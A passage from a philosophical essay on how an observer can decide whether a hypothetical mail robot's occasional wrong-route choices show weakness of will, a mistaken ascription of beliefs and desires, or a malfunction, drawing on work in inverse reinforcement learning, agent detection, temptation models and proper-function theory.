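By Bennett's standard, the mail robot's 40 trials are weak evidence that it is an agent, because it had the same two routes every time. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), he says that "one-shot deals are uninterpretable" and that observers must study whole classes of situations. The interpreter would learn more by blocking route A, moving the mailroom to another floor or closing a door. If the robot kept finding ways to deliver the mail, "it wants to deliver the mail" would explain its success across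 these changes, which a list of turns could not.

### A machine that looks up its answers

All of these tests rely mainly on what a system does or would do. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that this can never be enough. He imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time, so a very large team of programmers could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible and store the list in the machine.

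When the judge types a sentence, Block's machine finds the strings on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next sentence in it. When the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences and picks again. It can respond sensibly to anything she might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list.

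Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones seems brilliant until we learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His moves are good, but they are not evidence of his own intelligence. Block does not think every machine is like Jones. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it.

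Block also does not require a mind to work like a human one. He argues that if we met Martians who behaved as we do but whose brains used quite different methods, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent. He rules out only one kind of inner process, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what richer kind of processing intelligence needs.

Pelczar disagrees about the machine. On Pelczar's view, *input-output functionalism*, a system's cognitive properties depend on how its outputs depend on its inputs, and whatever lies in between is irrelevant. A body whose brain someone had replaced with an enormous set of spreadsheets would think just as its owner used to, provided that the spreadsheets preserved the relation between what came into the brain and what went out. (Pelczar makes a weaker claim about consciousness, that it accompanies these properties as a matter of natural law.)

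I think Block has the stronger argument about agency, because a machine that only retrieves what someone else worked out is not itself pursuing a purpose. But his example does little to weaken behavioural tests used as evidence. By his own rough calculation, the list would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies, correctly, that the machine need only be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. But someone who meets an actual system that copes with thousands of situations nobody planned for can still be confident that it is not looking up its answers.

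She should be more careful when a system performs well in only a few situations, or says only things that others have often said. The lookup machine could type "I knew I should have stopped, but I carried on" without having made any judgement about stopping. Its programmers would have thought only that Aunt Bertha might say so.

### Comparing devices and agents by Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the question into a calculation. It calls a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal that its behaviour nearly optimises. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is curved. A neural network that plays Go may also respond to each position by a fixed rule, but that rule is an enormous list of numbers,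 far longer than the description "it wants to win at Go".

Their method gives the two descriptions equal prior probability and compares how well each predicts the behaviour:

P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

The method calculates the probability of the behaviour by averaging over the possible goals under the agent hypothesis and over the possible rules under the device hypothesis. Neither hypothesis requires perfect regularity. For each goal, the agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The observer does not know the error rate, so the method also averages over all its possible values.

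Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared describing the triangle as a device, which chose each step according to what was in front of it and which way it had last moved, with describing it as an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. The following odds come from the probabilities they report.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
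|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

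The results mostly match what an onlooker would say. The slow trip to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of agency than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to lead there. Describing the system as an agent doesn't predict the random path well, and neither does describing it as a mechanism.

The path that changes direction is more troubling. Orseau and colleagues classified it as an agent's by using a version of the method that lets agents change goals along the way. If they had assumed a fixed goal, the method would have favored the device description by about a trillion to one. The classification depended on which kinds of agent the observer had thought of, and in these experiments the observer had only four possible goals to consider.

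The choice of devices matters as well. In principle, the researchers would consider every rule that a computer program can express and give shorter programs more weight. But one such program is a general planner that works out the best way to reach any goal. Adding the planner turns any agent into a device, and lengthens its description by no more than the planner's length. The researchers suggest also giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. This could make almost everything look like an agent, since the method doesn't penalize agents for planning, so they propose a penalty on goals to compensate.

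Suppose the agent hypothesis for the mail robot is that its only goal is to deliver the mail, for which route A is always better, and that it errs at some unknown rate. The device hypothesis is that it chooses between A and B with one fixed probability when it can see the charging station and another when it cannot. If every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, the agent hypothesis gives the observed series of 40 choices a probability of about 1 in 157 million, and the device hypothesis gives it about 1 in 348,000. The choices therefore favor the device hypothesis by about 450 to 1.

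The agent hypothesis does badly because the method assumes that the agent's errors are spread evenly over all 40 trials, whereas they all occurred in the 12 trials when the station was visible. Pettit counts systematic departures as evidence for agency, but here they count against it. If the interpreter allowed the agent's error rate to depend on whether the station was visible, the two hypotheses would give the choices exactly the same probability, and the method could not distinguish between them.

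This is also why the method cannot represent akrasia. Orseau and colleagues' agents have a goal and an error rate, but no judgement they could hold while acting against it. When Davidson's man leaves the tram and goes back to the park, the method could describe his return as a random error, in which case he did not go back intentionally, or as a change of goal, in which case he was no longer acting against his judgement. A high probability that a system is an agent therefore does not show whether it could be akratic.

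### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to Orseau and colleagues' definition for two other reasons. First, when a system has only one or two options, any description of its behaviour is already so short that describing its goal cannot shorten it. The mail robot is nearly such a case. Second, the definition considers only what the system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it does not have the goal of stopping it.

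"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. An experimenter can therefore look for agents by changing what a system's actions lead to and observing whether the system adapts.

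Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it sets off to the right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it sets off to the left. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should set off to the left because it will probably slide to the right.

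The mouse has to know about the ice before it can adapt. In the experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, it learns about the ice over many trials, and the experimenter waits until its behaviour has settled. An experimenter who did not wait might wrongly conclude that the mouse was not an agent, when its beliefs were only out of date.

The thermostat fails this test as well. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to the consequences of actions but the finished system usually does not.

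The distinction is useful for judging departures from ascribed beliefs and desires, even though it seems odd at first. A reader who commented on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* pointed out that most people think of agents as physical objects, not as objects combined with the history of their production. But suppose the mail robot kept taking route A after a landslide had blocked it, and changed only when its engineers reprogrammed it. The engineers would be the ones adjusting means to ends, so it would be strange to accuse the robot of ignoring its better judgement.

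The same reader's more serious criticism was that the test separates a system's general policy from what happens on a single occasion, and assumes that the policy stays fixed on that occasion. But people can reconsider a policy on the spot after one surprising event. The experimenter can still find that people are agents, since they adapt so readily, but the experiment becomes harder to interpret for the kind of agent that could be akratic.

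A system can also pass the test without judging what is best, since the mouse only has to learn which way to set off. Adaptation is good evidence that a system pursues a goal, and it answers the objection about the rock, but it does not show whether the system could think that it had chosen badly.

### Whether agency depends on a point of view

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their test depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They say that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a *reference frame* that the observer has to choose.

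An observer can treat a stick as part of the person using it or as a separate object. Which system is the source of an action depends on the variables in the observer's causal model. Goals are easy to ascribe. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes the observer counts. A system with a fixed rule adapts in the sense that it responds differently to different inputs, but not in the sense of changing its response to the same input.

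Abel and colleagues are right that an interpreter makes these choices, often without noticing, but they go too far when they call them arbitrary. The length of a shadow depends on the time of day, but it has a correct value once we agree on a time, and some times are more convenient than others. They themselves suggest that observers might choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations. By that standard, crediting a rock with the goal of convincing people that it is a rock is a bad choice, because it doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know.

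Their argument does give the interpreter a rule, to keep the same frame throughout. If she counts the mail robot's engineers as part of the system when she asks whether it is an agent, she must also count them when she asks whose judgement it acted against. Otherwise she could find the adaptability in the engineers and the bad choice in the robot, and accuse the robot of a weakness that neither has.

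### Real beliefs or a useful description

Philosophers disagree about what passing tests like these shows about a system. Realists such as Fodor think beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour. On Fodor's view, having a belief means standing in a certain computational relation to a representation inside one's head. For a realist, good predictions are evidence that the representations exist, but the evidence can mislead, as it does with Block's machine. Interpretationists think a system has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does, and that there is no further question about whether the beliefs are real.

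Under interpretationism, ascriptions can still be wrong. Bennett notes that even Dennett thinks there is a fact about whether something's behaviour has the right kind of pattern, and says that talk of a "stance" makes Dennett sound more permissive than he is. Bennett also separates the question of whether an animal has a belief from the question of whether that belief is a separate item inside it, which people tend to confuse. It can be true that an animal believes there is a fly in front of it even if no separate item inside the animal is that belief.

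*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives the realists some support. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of an agent's surroundings just from how the agent's choices change when those surroundings change. In one example, a doctor treats patients who may have either of two diseases. An observer who cannot see the diseases, but can vary who has them and watch how the treatment changes, can work out how common they are and whether one causes the other. The reconstruction is exact if the doctor always chooses the best treatment. In simulations with agents that sometimes chose badly, the method still identified the causal structure with high accuracy.

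An agent that adapts so well must somehow contain the information in the model, so its success cannot be an accident like the rock's. But the proof relies only on the agent's choices. A sufficiently large lookup table that produced the same choices would lead the observer to the same model, so she cannot learn from the result whether the agent uses the information as a realist thinks it does. An interpretationist would reply that an agent with all the right dispositions has everything we ordinarily mean by knowing what causes what.

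For most purposes, the interpreter does not need to settle this dispute. If the mail robot finds new ways to deliver the mail, adapts when the routes change, and goes wrong only in certain conditions, she can justifiably say that it wants to deliver the mail and believes that route A is reliable. The robot is then a plain agent in Pettit's sense, and she can sensibly describe a trip on route B as a departure from that belief and desire.

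Akrasia requires more, and on this point the realists are right to care about what happens inside the system. Suppose the robot gives each route a score and its wheels simply follow the higher one. If B scores higher and the robot takes B, it has followed the only verdict it reached. If A scores higher and the robot still takes B, something has stopped the wheels from following the score. Neither case is akrasia, because a robot built this way cannot intentionally act against its judgement.

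The robot may be akratic if it judges which route is better overall, that judgement does not by itself determine where it goes, and it can later recognise that it failed to act on that judgement. It might record that A was better, use the record to plan other trips, and treat its trip on B as a lapse to guard against rather than as new information about the routes. None of this appears in the table of 40 trials, and an interpreter who finds no sign of it should consider only malfunction and mistaken ascription.

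## Checking whether the ascription was mistaken

The interpreter can recheck what she ascribed to the mail robot by watching what it does in new conditions, without opening it up. She needs new conditions because the 40 trials she already has are compatible with too many beliefs and desires.

### What a failed prediction leaves open

When she predicted that the robot would always take route A, she assumed that she was right about its beliefs and its aim, and that it had no other desires that bear on the route. She also assumed that it chooses rationally and that its wheels take it where it has chosen to go. The six trips on B show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. If she is willing to believe that the robot chooses or steers badly, she can keep the whole ascription.

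Economists and computer scientists both try to work out what people want from what they choose, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Both face the problem that several sets of preferences can account for the same choices, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even an expert's behaviour reveals her rewards only up to a term that depends on her situation, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Suppose we credit the mail robot with a pleasure worth 5 whenever it enters the loading bay and a displeasure worth 5 whenever it leaves. If every trip starts and ends outside the bay, and the robot does not discount the future, these cancel out and the robot will make exactly the same choices as one that doesn't care about the bay.

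This ambiguity does little harm, since the best choice is the same either way. Economists often remove it by assuming they know what one option is worth. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which the researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero and measured the value of the next episode against that.

### Three accounts that fit any behaviour

The ambiguity is much worse when the chooser may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into behaviour, biases and mistakes included. Even an observer who knew the agent's *policy*, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, could not work out the goal from it, because for any policy and any goal, some planner produces that policy from that goal.

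Three combinations are always available:

- The agent is a perfect planner that wants exactly what it did. Its goal gives it one point for the action it actually takes in each situation and none for any other, and it picks the action with the most points.
- The agent has a fixed planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever the goal is. It might want nothing at all.
- The agent is a perversely bad planner with the opposite goal. It loses a point for each action it actually takes, and it always picks the worst action available.

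On the first account, the mail robot wanted to take route B on exactly six trials and route A on the other 34. On the second, it followed a fixed schedule without wanting anything. On the third, it wanted to take the other route on all 40 trials and made a mistake each time. All three accounts fit the table of trials as well as the charging explanation does.

Mistakes of this kind would be serious for anyone trying to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how far a helper's choices fall short of the best she could have done. If she knows only how the agent behaves, then whatever she does, the agent might have a goal for which her shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

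### Why simplicity does not choose

Most people would reject all three accounts as contrived and look for a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the goal. A program can easily work out the policy from any planner and goal that fit it, so no fitting account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three contrived accounts come close to that minimum, because a program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to add that the agent wants nothing, or that it wants to act exactly as it does.

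A sensible account of a person has to specify much more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. An account of what they really wanted would have to include how much the digits changed what people would pay for each good, and why the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change her mind, so a description of behaviour does not seem to settle which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture from this that the sensible account is longer than the contrived ones.

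Their argument about opposite goals is firmer. If we reverse both the goal and the planner in the sensible account, whatever it is, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. In any reasonable programming language, the new account is only slightly longer than the old one.

In the referees' reports published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one referee objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans. Another thought that the assumption about the complexity of sensible accounts needed more support, but the authors' reply persuaded this referee that it was reasonable. Given Everitt's theorem, the same referee saw little new in the result that behaviour does not determine the goal, and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

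Other critics have found a gap in the argument about length. Every contrived account includes the policy, so its program has to produce it. Perhaps the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour is to write down what she wants and how she thinks. If so, the contrived accounts would contain the sensible one plus a few extra lines, and simplicity would favour the sensible one. These critics add that the argument would also count against physics. The theory "At first there was nothing, and then a law made precisely these events happen" fits every observation ever made, but physicists do not take it seriously.

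The gap is real, but the reversed account is still only a few symbols longer than the sensible one, so simplicity is poor grounds for deciding whether a robot wants the mail to arrive or wants it lost. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. Both accounts predict the same trips, so either will do for prediction, but judging whether the robot went wrong requires knowing what it was trying to do.

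### Which assumptions would choose

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people judge each other's preferences using *normative assumptions* about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. People do not learn these assumptions from behaviour, because they need them before they can infer anything about goals from behaviour.

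The mail robot's interpreter can rule out the contrived accounts with three modest assumptions. If the robot's goals stay the same from trial to trial unless something changes them, it did not have a separate desire for each trip. If it would behave differently with different goals, it does not have a fixed planner. And if it gets what it wants more often than it would by choosing at random, it is not perversely bad at planning. Some strange accounts remain, such as one Armstrong and Mindermann mention that treats an agent as a perfect planner in some situations and a fixed one in the rest. The interpreter would need further assumptions to exclude every such mixture.

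With suitable assumptions, people can learn a great deal about preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust cite a model that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Such a model assumes that people mostly take the routes they prefer. That is reasonable for commuters, but an interpreter cannot assume the same of a system when checking whether it acted against its preferences.

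### A preference that changes with time

Some apparent cases of akrasia disappear under ascriptions that are not contrived at all. Suppose that someone can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 12. On day 0 she plans to wait for the 100, but on day 10 she takes the 50. She looks weak-willed, but she may value a reward according to this formula:

value = amount / (1 + days of delay)

| Day on which she judges | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 |
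|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 33 |

Both rewards gain value as they approach, but the nearer one gains faster at the end. She is indifferent on day 9 and prefers the 50 on day 10.

This pattern is called *hyperbolic discounting*. Under exponential discounting, by contrast, a reward loses a fixed proportion of its value for each day of delay. If that proportion is 10%, the 100 is worth 1.62 times as much as the 50 (2 × 0.9 × 0.9) on any day, so she will never change her mind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that only exponential discounting never produces reversals.

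Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30, with each event one step after the last. Before he joins, a man who discounts hyperbolically values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once he has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. An observer who sees him buy a membership and never use it might conclude that he is weak-willed, or that he never wanted to get fit. On this account, he did want to when he paid, but stopped wanting to when he had to start. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, an observer cannot learn enough from such a person's behaviour to work out which course of action is best by his own preferences.

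Banaś (2012), in *Akrasia*, reports that experiments have found hyperbolic discounting in both people and pigeons, and follows the psychologist George Ainslie in using it to explain weak-willed action. But if the person who takes the 50 on day 10 also judges it better by then, she is doing what she thinks best, so she is not akratic in Davidson's sense. Banaś more or less concedes this in describing a drinker who sincerely intends to stay sober, then changes his mind at the party and sincerely intends to drink. A judgement might also stay the same after the preference has changed, and the choice alone does not show whether it did.

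Someone who is not akratic may still be irrational. Banaś quotes Ainslie's story of Ms. Hyperbolic, who sells her winter coat cheaply every spring because next winter seems far away. Ms. Exponential buys it and sells it back to her every autumn for more. Ms. Hyperbolic gets what she wants at each sale but loses money every year.

A reversal does not prove that someone discounts hyperbolically, either. The economist Richard Thaler observed that most people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the value of an apple may differ from day to day. Someone who is hungry now has a good reason to want an apple now, but no reason to expect to be hungry on the same day next year.

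The cause of the change also affects which preference an interpreter should use to judge the behaviour. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests relying on the earlier preference if the person gave in to temptation, and on the later one if her circumstances changed, for example because she fell ill or had a child. A new mother who abandons her plan to sail round the world is still acting on her desires, but the interpreter's list of them is out of date.

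### A temptation that the agent foresees

Hyperbolic discounting removes the apparent akrasia by letting preferences change. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, keep the preferences fixed but make them apply to menus as well as to meals. Each dish has a value *u*, which is how good it seems from a distance, and a temptation value *v*, which matters only when the dish is on offer. At the table, a diner picks the dish with the highest total of the two. Beforehand, she values a menu as follows:

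U(menu) = max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*)

The subtracted term is the temptation of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she orders it. Suppose salad has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and a burger has *u* = 6. The result depends on how tempting the burger is.

| Menu | If the burger has *v* = 5 | If the burger has *v* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Eats salad; menu worth 10 | Eats salad; menu worth 10 |
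| Burger only | Eats burger; menu worth 6 | Eats burger; menu worth 6 |
| Both | Eats burger; menu worth 6 | Eats salad; menu worth 7 |

When *v* is 5, the burger totals 11 and the salad 10, so she orders the burger. In the morning she would still rather go to a restaurant that serves only salad. The same numbers account for both choices, though a friend who heard her state that preference and then watched her eat the burger might accuse her of weakness. Gul and Pesendorfer infer her attitude to temptation from how she ranks the menus. She prefers a menu with only salad to one with both dishes, so the burger tempts her. She is indifferent between the menu with both and one with only the burger, so she expects to give in.

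When *v* is 3, the diner resists the burger, but resisting leaves her 3 units worse off. An observer can use this loss to tell temptation from hyperbolic discounting, since either could produce the same lunch order. A diner who finds resistance tiring would give up as much as 3 units to have the burger taken off the menu, even though she is going to order the salad, whereas a hyperbolic discounter who knew she would order the salad would give up nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) show in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that their model covers the reversals that hyperbolic discounting was meant to explain and also allows for self-control, which the rival models do not.

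It is less obvious that the model removes akrasia. If the diner's verdict about what to eat is the total of *u* and *v*, then she follows her verdict when she orders the burger. But if her verdict is *u* alone, *v* might be a pull that overcomes it, and the model would then describe akrasia or compulsion. The equations are the same on both readings, so showing that she followed her verdict requires separate evidence of what she thought at lunch.

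Because the model gives each dish a fixed total, adding a third dish should never reverse the diner's choice between the other two, and a reversal would be evidence against the model. Suppose she orders salad when the alternative is a burger, but orders the burger when chocolate cake is also available. No fixed values of *u* and *v* can produce both orders. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, doubt that real people are as consistent as the model requires, since the ability to resist one temptation may depend on what else is available. They therefore let self-control weaken in the presence of temptation. Their version covers more behaviour than the original, so fewer observations could count against it.

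### Inferring what biased or ignorant people want

An interpreter who suspects that someone is biased or misinformed can compare many explanations at once. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that uses Bayes' rule to compare possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs, rate of hyperbolic discounting and tendency to choose at random. Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices in much the same way.

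Their examples use a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest path towards the café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. This is strange whichever she prefers, because the other branch was closer to where she started. The program infers that she either behaves very randomly or is a *naive* discounter, who does not foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her when she gets near them. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

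Beth has similar preferences but is a *sophisticated* discounter, who does foresee the temptation. She takes a longer route and reaches the café. But if the noodle shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth is aware of it, the detour has another possible explanation. She may have set out to eat noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. In that case, an observer who overlooked her false belief that the shop was open would wrongly conclude that she took the detour to avoid being tempted by doughnuts.

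Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and knew that the agent had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for Alice's path and to avoiding it for Beth's.
- In the second, the judges had no earlier trips to go on, and the agent might be misinformed. Of these judges, 31 wrote explanations of Alice's path and 40 of Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program agreed with them about which three explanations were the most plausible.
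- In the third, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, the café trip being Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so too.

The third result is the most surprising, because a program that ignored temptation would have inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. But the judges' 54% had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided. More importantly, Alice and Beth are invented, so the experiments compare the program with human opinion, not with what anyone wanted. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. Their method also depends on the biases they chose to include. It can identify Alice's hyperbolic discounting because they listed that among the possibilities. If she had a bias they hadn't listed, the method would have to treat its effects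 as noise.

The second experiment is more useful to an interpreter. When the judges did not know what the agent believed, they considered a missing belief or an ordinary preference before they considered temptation. Bayes' rule also makes those explanations more probable on the same evidence, because temptation explains Alice's path only if her liking for the café falls within a narrow range, whereas many different beliefs and preferences would explain it.

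Knowing about a bias can make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational traveller stays away regardless of which reward she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic traveller takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so the observer can infer her preference.

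### Four tests on the mail robot

A belief or desire that really explains the departures should also affect the system's behavior under other conditions, so the interpreter should change the conditions and check whether it does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that observers can narrow down an agent's goals by combining evidence from several environments.

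The best candidate for the mail robot is a desire to keep its battery charged. Routes A and B were worth 7 and 4, so B is the rational choice whenever charging is worth more than 3. This would explain why the robot took B on six of the twelve trips when it could see the charging station, if its battery was low on those six and not on the other six. The interpreter must also explain why the robot never took B on the 28 trips when it couldn't see the station. If half of those trips had also begun with a low battery, a robot that remembered where the station was should have gone there. So she has to add that the robot believes it can charge only when it sees the station, perhaps because people often move it. If the station never moves and the robot has a map, her explanation is doubtful.

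Changing what an agent knows can show which desire it is acting on. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent beat her, but he is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. The call fits both explanations, but if she could see his cards, her next decision would show whether she wanted to win or lose.

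For the robot, the easiest change is to start ten trips with a full battery and the station in view. If it took B because it needed to charge, it should now take A every time. If it had no desire to charge and took B half the time regardless, the chance of it taking A ten times in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. The interpreter should then start ten trips with a low battery, on which the robot should take B nearly every time. A low battery might also affect the steering directly, so she should finally keep the battery low but make the gauge read full. If the robot acts on what it believes about its battery, it will take A.

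One check is to **change the stakes**. If a delivery is worth *V*, route A is worth 0.9*V* − 2 and route B is worth 0.5*V* − 1 plus the value of charging. The robot should therefore prefer A when charging is worth less than 0.4*V* − 1, which is 3 for an ordinary parcel and 7 for an urgent one worth 20. If the robot, with a low battery, chooses A only when a parcel is worth more than 15, charging must be worth about 5 to it. The interpreter should raise the value of one parcel at a time, because a robot that expects many valuable deliveries has more reason to charge first.

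One test is to offer the robot a way to bind its later choices, as Beth does by taking a detour and gamblers do by asking a casino to turn them away. Suppose that each morning the robot can close route B to itself for the day. If charging is worth 5, a trip on B with a low battery is worth 9 and a trip on A is worth 7, so the robot should leave B open, since by closing it the robot would lose 2 units of value each time it needed to charge. If it closes B anyway, it apparently expects to make trips that it does not now want to make, and an overlooked desire to charge is not the whole explanation. Leaving B open is weaker evidence, because a naive agent like Alice would see no danger and leave it open too.

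**One check is to ask the system.** Dennett holds that what people say about their own beliefs is normally the best evidence of what they believe. But when someone's statements contradict each other or the plain facts, the interpreter must doubt either the person's authority about their own mind or their rationality, and Dennett thinks neither position is stable. Answers also depend on circumstances. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) follows the same people over time and finds that the patience they report shifts with their current income, which it treats as a bias in their answers.

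If the robot can report its reasons, the interpreter should record them before each trip and check whether they predict the route. "Going to charge" is good evidence if the robot reports it before trips on B and never before trips on A. The report is much weaker evidence if it comes only after the trip, or if the robot drives past the station without stopping.

### When a new desire is only a patch

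The behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires fit any data too easily. Dennett compares the complaint to Molière's joke about a doctor who says a sleeping powder works because it has the power to cause sleep. "It took B because it felt like taking B" is an explanation of this kind, but "It took B because it needed to charge" can be tested, since it would be false if the battery were full.

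The interpreter can write down her predictions before she runs the tests, so that she doesn't invent a desire to fit the results. She should also measure the desire in more than one way. If changing the parcels shows that charging is worth 5, adding a penalty of more than 2 to route B should send the robot back to A when it has an ordinary parcel and a low battery. If it takes a penalty of 10, the figure of 5 described only the first set of trials. Some disagreement is normal because neither measurement will be exact, but if she has to change the value for every experiment, she isn't measuring a desire.

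The clearest sign of a patch is that the interpreter answers each failed test by ascribing another desire. Suppose the robot still takes route B on half the trials with a full battery. She could say that it likes to top up. If it then drives past the charging station without stopping, she could say that it likes to look at charging stations. She may be right, but then the robot should also turn aside for a station on another route, and keep doing so after the station is disconnected. If it does neither, she should drop the ascribed desire and check the steering.

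## Looking for a malfunction

An engineer who checks the mail robot's steering already assumes that the steering is supposed to take the robot where it has chosen to go. Without such a standard, she could learn how the steering behaves but not whether it behaves wrongly. A stone that rolls off a hillside path has not malfunctioned, because nothing about the stone was supposed to keep it on the path.

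### Where the standard comes from

For most artefacts, a designer's intention sets the standard for malfunction. A can opener that won't open cans is broken, rather than just an odd piece of metal, because someone made it to open cans. The mail robot's interpreter can look up each part's purpose in the specification. But doctors call some human hearts defective even though nobody designed them.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) bases the standard on a thing's history. Roughly, a thing has a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. Past hearts pumped blood, which helped to spread the genes that build hearts. A diseased heart has the same history, so it is supposed to pump even if it can't. A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it. A can opener that works on a new principle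 isn't a copy of anything, but it gets its function from its inventor's intention.

Garson, who defends a recent version of this theory, gives the example of zebras' stripes. Their function is to deter biting flies if zebras have stripes today partly because stripes deterred flies in the past. A trait's function depends on its history, so a trait can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. A trait can also have a function that it usually fails to perform. As Millikan points out, most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, but attracting one is still their function.

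The theory has an odd consequence, which Millikan accepts. If randomly drifting molecules happened to form an exact double of you, the double's heart would have no history and so no function, and it could stop without malfunctioning. Millikan compares such a heart to fool's gold because it would only appear to have a purpose.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function, without reference to its history, as whatever the part can do that helps to explain what the whole system can do. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but her function there is the task that helps to explain how the line makes its product. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping explains how blood carries oxygen around the body. This definition fits the way people discover functions. William Harvey, for example, worked out what the heart does two centuries before anyone knew about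 natural selection.

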